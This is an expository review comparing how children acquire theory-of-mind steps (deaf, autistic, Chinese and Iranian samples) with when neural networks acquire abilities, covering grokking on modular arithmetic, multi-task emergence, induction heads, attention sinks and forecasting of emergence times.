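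### Deaf children: years later, in the same order

Most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born, so these children can miss years of conversation about what people want, think and feel. Deaf children whose deaf parents sign to them from the start have these conversations. In 2005 Peterson, Wellman and Liu found that these native signers moved through the scale as fast as hearing children, while deaf children from hearing families were far behind, so deafness itself doesn't cause the delay.

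The 2012 study included 31 deaf children from hearing families and 44 autistic children. The table compares them with two groups of typically developing children, one of about the same age and one of preschoolers.

| | Preschoolers | Deaf, hearing parents | Autistic | Typical, similar age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 23 | 31 | 44 | 29 |
| Mean age in years | 4.8 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Different desires | 96% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
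| Different beliefs | 83% | 94% | 86% | 100% |
| Access to knowledge | 74% | 64% | 70% | 100% |
| False belief | 43% | 52% | 43% | 100% |
| Hidden emotion | 22% | 19% | 52% | 79% |
| Sarcasm | 4% | 3% | 23% | 41% |

The deaf children passed an average of 3.3 of the six tasks and the preschoolers 3.2, although the deaf children were almost five years older. Yet 29 of the 31 deaf children (94%) fit the hearing children's order exactly, and reproducibility was again 0.98. Jones, Gutierrez and Ludlow (2015), in *Confronting the language barrier*, also found that deaf children performed like younger hearing children, and interpreted this as a delay rather than a lasting deficit.

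Not every sample shows the whole order. In *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children*, Swedish children found the tasks on different beliefs and access to knowledge about equally hard. The large gap between those two tasks in the Australian deaf group (94% against 64%) may therefore not be typical of deaf children elsewhere.

Late signers might understand other minds but fail the tasks because they can't follow the stories. This is a real possibility because a child who misunderstands a comprehension question fails the whole task. The deaf group scored lower on average than the preschoolers on a grammar test, and within the deaf group, grammar and theory-of-mind scores correlated at 0.85. Jones and colleagues also found that children who understood sign language better were more likely to pass one of their false-belief tasks.

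But difficulty with the stories can't be the whole explanation. Ninety-four percent of the deaf children passed each of the first two tasks, which have much the same format as the ones they failed. Peterson and colleagues found that deaf children were still behind after they adjusted statistically for age and grammar. Macaulay, in *Family Influences on the Cognitive Development of Profoundly Deaf Children*, cites nonverbal test results as further evidence that these children do not fail merely because the story is too hard to follow. Weak language could also cause the delay as well as make it harder to measure. If children learn about beliefs partly by hearing or seeing people talk about them, weak language and late theory of mind should go together, and adjusting for language would remove part of the delay researchers want to explain.

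*Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* argues that false-belief studies give no decisive reason to think that language-delayed deaf people have a distinctive problem with everyday social understanding, and that claiming they do may stigmatize them. This criticism matters for how we describe deaf people, but it doesn't change the order in which people pass the tests.

It is less clear whether late signers catch up. Peterson and colleagues mention longitudinal evidence that many pass false belief and hidden emotion tests by age 10 to 12. The evidence is less encouraging for more advanced skills. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, discusses a study that followed children from about age 7½ to 9½ and tested whether they noticed when a character had said something tactless. Deaf children improved about as fast as hearing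 children, so the gap did not close. However, the test required children to understand complex written language, so it may have measured reading as much as social understanding. According to OECS, the delay is shrinking among younger deaf children as more of them receive cochlear implants early enough to hear their families talk.

### China and Iran: two steps change places

Late conversation can slow development without changing its order, but comparisons between countries suggest that the order depends partly on culture, not only on how children's minds mature. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (2006) compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia and found a largely common sequence with some cultural differences. The main difference is in the second and third steps. American and Australian children typically accept that people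 can hold different beliefs before they understand that someone who hasn't looked doesn't know. Chinese children typically learn these in the opposite order, and OECS reports the same reversal in Japan and Singapore.

The proposed explanation is that children first learn what adults around them talk about and value. In the studies that OECS cites, Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing, and American parents more about thinking. OECS connects this with a Confucian emphasis on knowledge that everyone should share and an American emphasis on each person's right to an opinion. Such a broad explanation is easy to construct after the fact, so it helps that researchers then used it to make a prediction. Iran differs from China in language and religious tradition, but its families also tend to stress respect for parents, avoiding disputes and acquiring knowledge. In *Culture and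 the sequence of steps in theory of mind development*, Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011) correctly predicted that Iranian children would follow the Chinese order. They tested 58 Iranian and 77 Australian children aged 3 to 6.

Overall, the Iranian children had progressed as far along the scale as the Australian children, but had reached two of the steps in the opposite order. Having a brother or sister was associated with faster progress in Australia but not in Iran, and was not related to the order of the steps in either country.

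Some children understand that people can hold different beliefs without yet understanding access to knowledge, and others show the reverse, so neither idea can be necessary for the other. If the tasks are equally hard in every language, the reversal also counts against a single general ability that passes one fixed threshold after another. The tasks may not be equally hard, because translation can make a question clearer or more obscure. Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006) discuss evidence that the way an experimenter presents a false-belief task affects whether children pass. Sobel found in two meta-analyses that success on the misleading-box task depends on age and on whether the question is about another person's belief or about what the child used to think. Strictly speaking, researchers have ordered tasks rather than the abilities the tasks are meant to measure. An accident of translation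 is still an unlikely cause of the reversal, because it would have to shift the results in the same direction in languages as unrelated as Chinese and Persian.

The two steps whose order varies are also close in difficulty. Among the hearing preschoolers in the table, 83% passed the different-beliefs task and 74% passed the access-to-knowledge task, a difference of two children. A modest cultural influence might reverse that gap, whereas false belief is much harder than either. Culture seems less able to change which step comes first. According to *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study*, children talk about what people want before they talk about what people think, whether they are learning English, Chinese, Spanish or a sign language.

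The evidence about what parents say is a correlation between countries, which may also differ in other causes. Symeonidou (2023) found that children's ability to reflect on their own thoughts and to suppress a first response predicted theory of mind in Scotland. In Japan, only age predicted it. Cultural differences also don't appear on every test. Wang compared 126 Chinese and 83 Australian children in middle childhood and found no difference on two tests, while the Chinese children scored lower on two others.

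### Autism: a similar delay in a different order

Autistic children are also late on the scale, which OECS attributes more to neurology than to missed conversation. In the 2012 study, their overall progress did not differ significantly from that of the deaf children after Peterson and colleagues adjusted for age and language. But they tended to pass the hidden emotion task before the false belief task. Nine of the 44 autistic children passed hidden emotion but failed false belief, compared with one of the 68 typically developing children and none of the deaf children.

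A flaw in the original hidden-emotion task might have produced this result. Children could pass by pointing at a face that was meant to look neutral but that many people saw as angry. Peterson and colleagues fixed this by also asking why the boy tried to look that way, and the reversal remained. With the two steps swapped, 80% of the autistic children fit the scale.

Two groups can therefore be about equally late and still differ in what they learn next, just as Iranian and Australian children can develop at the same pace but in different orders. A child's surroundings can affect either the pace or the order. Having signing parents helps a deaf child reach the same steps sooner, in the same order. Growing up in Tehran instead of Brisbane seems to swap two of the steps without slowing the child down.

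## Small networks learning several kinds of arithmetic at once

Researchers can train a small neural network on several related tasks from different random starts, change one setting at a time, and record when it learns each task. They can't rerun a child's development with one thing changed, though comparisons between groups of children can show that pace and order vary separately.

Many of these experiments use *modular arithmetic*, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks add modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. There are few possible questions, so researchers can easily check everything a network has learned. Networks also tend to learn modular arithmetic abruptly.

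### How grokking works

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, because it had memorized answers without finding a rule. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands of *epochs*, or passes through the training data. After about 10,000 epochs it rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump, called *grokking*, in 2022.

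Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that each number corresponds to an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn gives the remainder automatically. The network uses five such circles at once. On a circle with frequency *k*, moving from one number to the next turns the angle by *k*/113 of a full circle. To add *a* and *b*, the network scores each possible answer *c* by combining five waves of the form

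cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

All five waves peak together only at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

Once they knew the method, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints by removing the five frequencies and measuring how much this hurt performance on the training pairs. In the first 1,400 epochs the network just memorized the training answers. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 the removal did more and more damage, so the network was relying increasingly on the circle method, although its test performance had hardly changed. Test performance jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the network was losing its memorized answers. The network had therefore built most of the method before the ability showed in tests.

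*Weight decay*, a training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, drives the change. A weight stays large only if training keeps pushing it back up, and memorizing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the circle method does. Once both give the right answers on the training pairs, weight decay gradually removes the memorized ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorizes and one that generalizes. With less weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to generalize, and with no weight decay or anything else to discourage complicated solutions, they never did. With enough training data, performance on training and test pairs improved together.

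Later work by Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), *Two Speeds of Learning*, supports the idea of a slow build-up. They studied a network's final layer, which produces the answer, separately from the earlier layers. On three kinds of task, the earlier layers improved slowly throughout training while the final layer quickly fitted the training data. But they traced one reported case of grokking, on images of handwritten digits, to an unusual training setup that had made the earlier layers worse at first, so a late jump doesn't always come from slow hidden progress.

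### Two tasks in one network

Most grokking experiments train a network on one task. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained one network on several arithmetic tasks at once, all modulo 97. The network, a two-layer transformer with about 300,000 parameters, takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and processes them through shared layers. Separate output layers then give the answer for each task. Every example trains the network on all the tasks, so adding a task doesn't reduce the training on the others.

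Xu used half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the other half. Xu tried six levels of weight decay, from 0 to 1.0, with three seeds at each, and counted a task as learned at the step when its test accuracy first reached 90%. With no weight decay, the networks never generalized, even in runs as long as 250,000 steps.

In the first experiment, the network learned multiplication and addition. The table gives the average step at which it learned each, and the last column gives the lag between the two as a fraction of the time taken to learn the later task.

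| Weight decay | Multiplication | Addition | Lag | Lag as share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,133 | 13,333 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 16,200 | 16,267 | 67 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 28,267 | 28,467 | 200 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 45,067 | 45,167 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 98,833 | 97,967 | −866 | −0.9% |

This is close to coupled emergence. Reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes both tasks take about seven times as long to learn, but the average lag between them never exceeds 1.5% of training. At a weight decay of 1.0, the standard deviation between seeds is about 2,700 steps, more than ten times the average lag, so a seed that is slow to learn one task is slow to learn the other too. Xu saved checkpoints every 100 or 200 steps, so some of the lags are near the smallest the experiment could measure.

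Xu writes that multiplication came first in every two-task run except one, in which addition led by 100 steps. That doesn't fit the bottom row of the table, where addition leads by an average of 866 steps over three runs. A single 100-step lead can't produce that average. The three-task results include a run with the same seed, weight decay and 100-step gap that Xu describes, so Xu may have confused the two experiments. Either way, the two-task averages put addition first at the lowest weight decay.

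### Three tasks and an unreliable order

The second experiment added a third task, *x*² + *y*², which I'll call "squares" in the table below for short.

The table shows three of the five nonzero levels of weight decay. The last column gives the time between learning the first and last tasks, divided by the time taken to learn all three.

| Weight decay | Seed | Multiplication | Squares | Addition | First-to-last lag as share of training |
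|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 | 41% |
| 1.0 | 137 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 2024 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 42 | 62,100 | 62,400 | 62,300 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 137 | 51,900 | 53,600 | 53,300 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 2024 | 47,800 | 47,800 | 47,800 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 42 | 159,000 | 165,800 | 162,900 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 137 | 225,300 | 232,400 | 227,500 | 3% |
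| 0.1 | 2024 | 149,300 | 145,900 | 149,200 | 2% |

Xu reports in the abstract that the networks learn multiplication first, then squares, then addition, "with consistent delays across seeds". All three runs at a weight decay of 1.0 follow this order, but only six of the 15 runs with nonzero weight decay do. Squares are learned last in five of the nine runs at 0.3 or below. In one run at 0.1, squares are learned first and multiplication last.

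The order of multiplication and addition is more consistent across runs. Multiplication comes first in 12 of the 15 runs and ties with addition in two. In the remaining run, it is only 100 steps behind. Squares come before addition in eight runs, after it in five, and tie with it in two, which is roughly what chance would produce. A forecaster could reasonably expect multiplication before addition in this setup, but would have little basis for predicting when squares would come.

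The delays are not consistent either. At a weight decay of 1.0, the network learns addition 1,600, 3,300 or 12,600 steps after multiplication, depending on the seed. Those delays are 13%, 21% and 70% of the training it had done when it learned multiplication. The delay can differ even with the same seed. When Xu trained seed 42 again as the baseline for another experiment, the network learned the three tasks in the same order, at steps 18,200, 23,400 and 25,600, but the delay between multiplication and addition fell from 12,600 steps to 7,400. Xu doesn't explain the difference. Small changes in the code or in rounding might be enough to cause it, since training can be sensitive to tiny differences in the starting weights.

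Adding the third task, squares, also increased the average lag between multiplication and addition at all five levels of weight decay. At a weight decay of 1.0, it rose from 200 steps to about 5,800. The lag between two tasks learned on their own may therefore not reliably predict the lag between them when the network is learning other tasks too.

Weight decay affects the time before a network learns its first task much more than the gaps between tasks. The average lag between tasks falls from 23% of training at a weight decay of 1.0 to between 1% and 5% at the lower levels. If lower weight decay slowed everything equally, this share would stay the same. One possible explanation is that learning all three tasks depends on the same change in the network, which takes much longer to begin when weight decay is weak.

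### Is multiplication easier?

Xu suggests that the network learns multiplication first because it is nonlinear, then squares because they share its multiplicative structure, and addition last because it is algebraically different. Xu proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it fits only some of the runs. It also doesn't match Xu's single-task runs at a weight decay of 1.0, where networks learned squares first, in 2,000 to 2,500 steps. Addition took 2,500 to 3,100 steps and multiplication 2,600 to 3,000. Learning all three together took at least four times as long and produced a different order.

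There is a mathematical reason to expect modular addition and multiplication to be about equally hard, because apart from the number zero, multiplication modulo a prime is addition with the numbers relabeled. Modulo 5, for example, every number from 1 to 4 is a power of 2: 2¹ is 2, 2² is 4, 2³ leaves a remainder of 3, and 2⁴ leaves 1. To multiply 4 by 3, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, and 2⁵ leaves 2, as does 12. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that this works for any prime modulus, given a suitable base. For a network that starts out with arbitrary symbols for the numbers, neither labeling is obviously harder to learn.

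Whether networks learn addition or multiplication first depends on the setup, even though the two tasks have almost the same mathematical structure. *ILDR* (2026) reports that networks each trained on one operation learned multiplication at step 3,900, addition at 4,400 and division at 9,100. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), however, the delay between memorizing and generalizing was longer for multiplication (3,320 steps) than for addition (960 steps), both modulo 97.

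### One shared process, several arrival times

Xu argues that the three tasks do not need three separate transitions. To show this, Xu tracked two properties of the attention weights, which control how the network combines its inputs. The first is how strongly a single direction dominates one of the weight matrices. The second is how much the result of applying two of the matrices depends on their order.

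In a run that generalizes, the second property rises to a peak and then collapses as the first grows, so a plot of one against the other forms a loop. In the run with seed 42 and a weight decay of 1.0, the second property peaked at step 17,600. The network learned multiplication 300 steps later, learned squares while the property was declining, and learned addition at step 30,500, when the weights had largely settled. Xu concludes that the shared layers reorganize once and that each task becomes solvable at a different point in that reorganization. This is like the earlier example, in which a single growing ability passes an easy test before a hard one.

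A network has only one set of weights at any step, so any graph of those weights will show a single shared path, however many separate processes are going on. The finding that there is one loop instead of three is more informative. But Xu also found signs of separation between the tasks. The output layers for different tasks pointed in almost unrelated directions, and in the two-task runs at a weight decay of 1.0, the changes that would improve one task were only weakly aligned with those that would improve the other.

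The order in which networks learn the tasks also changes between runs, which a single process with fixed thresholds can't produce. In one run at a weight decay of 0.1, the network learned squares 3,400 steps before multiplication, and in another it learned them 7,100 steps after. The spacing of checkpoints can't explain gaps this large. Either the path of training or the points at which tasks become solvable must differ between runs.

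An intervention gives better evidence of a shared cause. Xu identified the main directions in which the weights move during training, then removed a fraction of the part of each update that lay outside those directions. The table shows the effect on the three-task network.

| Fraction removed | Multiplication | Squares | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18,200 | 23,400 | 25,600 |
| 1% | 21,200 | 28,800 | 35,200 |
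| 7% | 44,600 | 49,600 | 56,000 |
| 10% | not learned | not learned | not learned |

All three tasks were delayed together, and at 10% the network learned none of them within 60,000 steps. In the two-task network, removing 7% tripled the time to learn but left the tasks only 200 steps apart. In a related two-task experiment, a similar intervention along random directions had no effect, which suggests that the delay was not just a general effect of interfering with training. The tasks therefore seem to depend on some of the same small updates. The results in the table come from one seed and one level of weight decay, so it is unclear how general this is.

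Nobody has yet measured when the circuit for each task forms in these runs. Xu dates the tasks by test accuracy, which can jump long after a circuit starts to form. Xu also reports an internal warning signal before every jump, and a companion paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), reports the same for two other kinds of task. But in the three-task runs the signal appears at about the same time for all three tasks, so it doesn't show which task's accuracy will jump next.

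### Separate jumps without a neural network

Staggered jumps might be specific to neural networks or to the way people train them. Mallinar and colleagues tested a different kind of learner, a *recursive feature machine*. It fits the training data exactly, works out which combinations of inputs affect its predictions most, gives them more importance, and fits the data again. It has no layers or weight decay, and its training error is zero from the first round instead of falling gradually.

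The model that Mallinar and colleagues studied still groks modular addition. Its test accuracy stayed near zero for the first several rounds and then quickly rose to 100%, but the combinations of inputs it relied on became steadily more regular throughout. When the researchers gave ordinary learners inputs that already had this kind of regular structure, the learners could generalize without the repeated rounds. The slow part is therefore finding a useful way to represent the numbers.

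They also trained the machine on two tasks at once, *x* + *y* and *x*² + *y*², modulo 61. Its accuracy rose in two separate jumps, one for each task. According to the text, addition came first, which would be the opposite of Xu's order at high weight decay. However, the graph's caption numbers the tasks in the reverse order, so it isn't certain which jump belongs to which task. The experiment, a short illustration in an appendix, shows that separate jumps can happen without a neural network, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

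Mallinar and colleagues conclude more broadly that an explanation of grokking that depends on the size of a network's weights cannot be general. That seems right, but weight decay can still explain the timing in networks that use it. Xu's networks took about seven times as long to generalize with weight decay of 0.1 as with 1.0. Some other process may determine the timing in other learners.

### Which tasks help each other

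Training on related tasks can speed up learning, slow it down or make an otherwise difficult task possible. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic, again modulo 97. A network trained on addition, subtraction or multiplication alone could generalize from 30% of the pairs, but one trained on all three needed more data. With enough data, it learned all three, which they call *co-grokking*, but multiplication improved most slowly.

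That is the reverse of Xu's usual order. Several differences between the two experiments might explain it. Furuta and colleagues included subtraction, used one layer instead of Xu's two, and gave the network a symbol indicating which operation to perform, while Xu's network had a separate output layer for each task. Neither paper tests which difference is responsible.

Other mixtures helped. The expression *a*² + *ab* + *b*² is hard to learn because it can't be factored into simpler sums. A network trained on it alone needed 80% of the pairs, but 30% was enough when Furuta and colleagues added the similar-looking expressions *a*² + *b*² and (*a* + *b*)². Adding (*a* + *b*)³ also raised accuracy on harder cubic expressions, but accuracy leveled off before the network had fully learned them.

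Furuta and colleagues also moved frozen parts of a trained network into a new one. The part that represents the numbers transferred well between addition and subtraction, but not between either of them and multiplication. The part that does the calculation transferred between addition and multiplication. This is what one would expect if multiplication is addition with the numbers relabeled, since the method would be the same but the arrangement of numbers would differ. But the calculating part of a network trained on subtraction didn't even help a new network learn subtraction, so failed transfers are weak evidence that two tasks use different methods.

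Having a closely related task in the mixture can matter more than having many tasks. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on between one and 16 integer tasks, then gave them 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given number. Networks trained on eight tasks, including finding the next number, reached 72% accuracy. Without that task, accuracy fell to 17%, and with all 16 tasks it was 21%. Part of the drop with 16 tasks came from having less practice on each one, since doubling that network's training raised its score to 36%. The eight-task network that had trained on finding the next number scored 8% on modular addition and zero on sorting, which suggests that "related" needs a narrow definition. These experiments measure how quickly a network learns something new, not when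 abilities emerge during the original training.

### From small arithmetic tasks to large models

These experiments are good at ruling out general claims. In some runs, Xu's three-task network learned addition long after multiplication, so sharing weights and training examples doesn't guarantee that abilities arrive together. The same intervention delayed or prevented all three tasks, so a long lag doesn't prove that two abilities have nothing in common. Because the runs take little compute, researchers can also repeat them and discover that an order that looks consistent at one setting doesn't hold at another.

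The lags are unlikely to be the same size in large models. Xu's networks have about 300,000 parameters and learn at most three tasks, each with exact answers. They also train repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, and the fastest three-task run went through its training pairs more than 1,300 times before it learned multiplication. Large language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, and Nanda and colleagues found that the delay between memorizing and generalizing disappears with enough data. If Xu's networks learn the tasks close together because all of them depend on the same long plateau ending, models without such a plateau might not learn related tasks so close together.

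Large models also contain many more circuits, and the methods that revealed the hidden progress in small networks require researchers to know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished circle method before they could trace it through earlier checkpoints, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Mallinar and colleagues point out that their own measures of progress also require either a fully trained model or an understanding of the method the model ends up using.

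## Induction heads: one circuit, several effects and an early warning

Researchers know in detail how trained language models perform *induction*, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. This ability depends on a small circuit that forms early in training. Because researchers know the circuit's parts, they can check which other changes arrive with it, which come later, and whether the first part to form gives warning of the rest.

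### How the circuit works

A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds information to these lists. An *attention head* is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, it computes a query, which encodes what kind of earlier token would be useful, and compares this query with a key computed from each earlier token. The closer the match, the more information the head copies from that token.

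Suppose a text contains A followed by B, then some other tokens, then A again. The circuit predicts B in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* copies information from each token to the one after it. The list for B now includes a record that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, at the second A, an *induction head* looks for tokens whose record matches A, and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

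The induction head can't find B without the record from step 1, so the previous-token head is a precursor of the ability. The two heads must also be in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form the circuit. Because the method works for any A and B, researchers test it on random tokens repeated in the same order, which a model can't predict from what it knows about language.

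### Several changes in one window

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) follows 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is one meaning of *in-context learning*. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms) and then stayed there, regardless of model size. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

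The change also left a visible bump in the average loss. An ability such as arithmetic affects too few tokens to show up there.

Predictions for single words suggest that the models had learned to copy patterns from earlier in the text. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language would be unlikely to have made the second prediction worse.

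This looks like coupled emergence, with the circuit as the shared cause. But Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their larger models, and they acknowledge that something else, such as learning to combine layers at all, might have produced both the heads and the jump. They tested this by changing the architecture so that a head could blend each token's key with the previous token's key, which does the previous-token head's job without a second layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier.

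In small models, removing the induction heads removed most of the in-context learning. Barez and colleagues point out that this shows only that the finished model needs the heads, not that their formation caused the ability to develop. The architecture change is therefore better evidence about timing, though it had less effect in larger models.

### Why the circuit forms abruptly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small two-layer networks that had parts of the circuit in place from the start of training. Networks given perfect previous-token attention still learned abruptly. Supplying the whole first-layer part shortened the abrupt phase from about 200,000 steps to 75,000. The loss fell smoothly from the start only when everything except the final copying was supplied. The precursor is therefore necessary, but other parts of the circuit must also form.

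A simplified model shows why such parts produce a jump. Suppose performance depends on the product of three strengths, *a*, *b* and *c*, and is perfect when the product is 1. Training then improves *a* at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*)

and the other two in the same way. When *b* and *c* are weak, improving *a* brings little benefit, so training hardly changes it. If all three start at 0.1, their product takes about 8.1 units of time to reach one eighth, and only 1.0 more to reach one half. If *b* and *c* are already at 1, there is no plateau, and *a* reaches one half after 0.6 units.

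Two theoretical studies of simplified transformers bear on the order in which the circuit's parts form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) derives that three parameters of the circuit always emerge in the same order. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find that slight regularities in the data strengthen previous-token attention and matching from the start of training. Both grow steadily while the loss hardly changes, and the loss falls sharply once they are strong enough. If so, the circuit's formation doesn't depend on a chance event, which gives some reason to expect its timing to be regular.

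### Few-shot learning depends on other heads

"In-context learning" can also mean *few-shot learning*. A user puts several examples of a task in a prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model can do the next one without further training. Many researchers assumed that induction heads were responsible for this too.

Yin and Steinhardt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which encode the task instead of copying particular tokens, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because the two kinds of head overlap in behavior, when they removed the strongest heads of one kind, they kept any that were also among the strongest of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way harmed few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads,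 while removing function-vector heads harmed it substantially.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually throughout training, but it depends mainly on the function-vector heads. Another measure of in-context learning improved at the same point as the induction heads appeared and then stopped improving.

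The two kinds of head may still be causally related. Many function-vector heads began as strong induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw none change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may make the later mechanism easier to learn. They haven't tested this by blocking induction during training, and some function-vector heads never went through an induction phase.

### Attention sinks form on a different schedule

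A head's attention weights normally have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. In trained models, it often attends to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this pattern an *attention sink*. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes sinks as a store for surplus attention that may contribute nothing to the output. Sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters when the weights could add up to any total. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that sinks keep a model from mixing information from too many tokens.

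Sinks and induction heads are both attention patterns that appear during training, so they might be parts of one transition. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked both in three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B trained on the text collection The Pile, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE trained on another, DCLM. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about a billion for each token. The table gives the first tested checkpoint, in billions of training tokens, at which each model reached each milestone.

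| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of all heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of all heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu concludes that in the two DCLM models, induction came 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks. This ratio compares when a model has three induction heads with when half of all its heads are sinks, so it depends heavily on the chosen milestones. With a 10% threshold for sinks, the ratio in OLMoE falls from 21 to 2. But OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier. The order is clearest in OLMo, which had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and no sinks at 52 billion. Sinks then went from 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. In Pythia, both patterns appeared between the checkpoints at 1 and 6 billion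 tokens, so the data can't show which came first.

The heads that perform induction also change during training. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end. Of all the heads in either set, only 29% to 33% were in both. In OLMo, the original head kept doing induction and others started. In Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads stopped. Those that became attention sinks no longer mattered for induction, but one OLMoE head still mattered even though it now located earlier copies of the current token. Removing it lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.1 percentage points, a large drop given that these models scored only about 4% to 5%.

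These are single runs, so another seed might produce a different gap or a different turnover of heads. But they show that an ability can persist while the components behind it change, so monitoring one particular head could fail to track the ability.

Most *retrieval heads*, which copy relevant information from a long text, may form even later. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted them in one OLMo-2 run. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens and then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449.

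### Predicting the time from the training settings

Researchers can estimate when induction heads will form before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of text passages per update (*B*) and the number of tokens in each passage (*C*). The number of training tokens at which induction heads began to form was approximately

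*N* = 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages raises the token count by 55% but reduces the number of updates by 23%. The formula's estimates correlated at 0.986 with the observed times. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers repeated six settings with two more seeds and found little variation.

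The formula may not apply to very different data. Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads formed after fewer updates when passages were longer, but Gibson and colleagues' theory predicts that longer sequences delay them. A longer passage of ordinary text gives the model more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from, while a longer sequence in an artificial task may mostly make the right token harder to find. The heads need repetition in both cases. They never formed when pairs of tokens recurred too rarely, or when a repeated token was too seldom followed by the same token as before.

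Other attention patterns may form at less regular times. Batch size has a similar effect on attention that follows grammar, but some patterns in small networks form at times that vary widely with the random seed.

### Forecasting each run separately

A formula based on training settings gives the same prediction for every seed. Howe, in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), tried to predict the remaining differences between seeds. Howe's main criticism of earlier warning signals is that nobody had scored them as forecasts. A useful forecast must come early enough, give a range for when the ability will emerge, and avoid false alarms in runs where it never does.

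Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed. They learned an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and some stretches repeated. The distance between repeats varied, so a network couldn't succeed by always copying from a fixed number of tokens back. Howe counted a network as able to predict repeats once it predicted random tokens at least 2 nats better the second time they appeared, on two tests in a row. The networks reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The early warning came before that, when a previous-token head in the first layer passed a set strength.

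The alarms came in almost exactly the same order as the networks gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). Each alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the ability emerged, with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the time to emergence. The networks' slight early improvement at copying did not predict when they would gain the ability (correlation −0.03).

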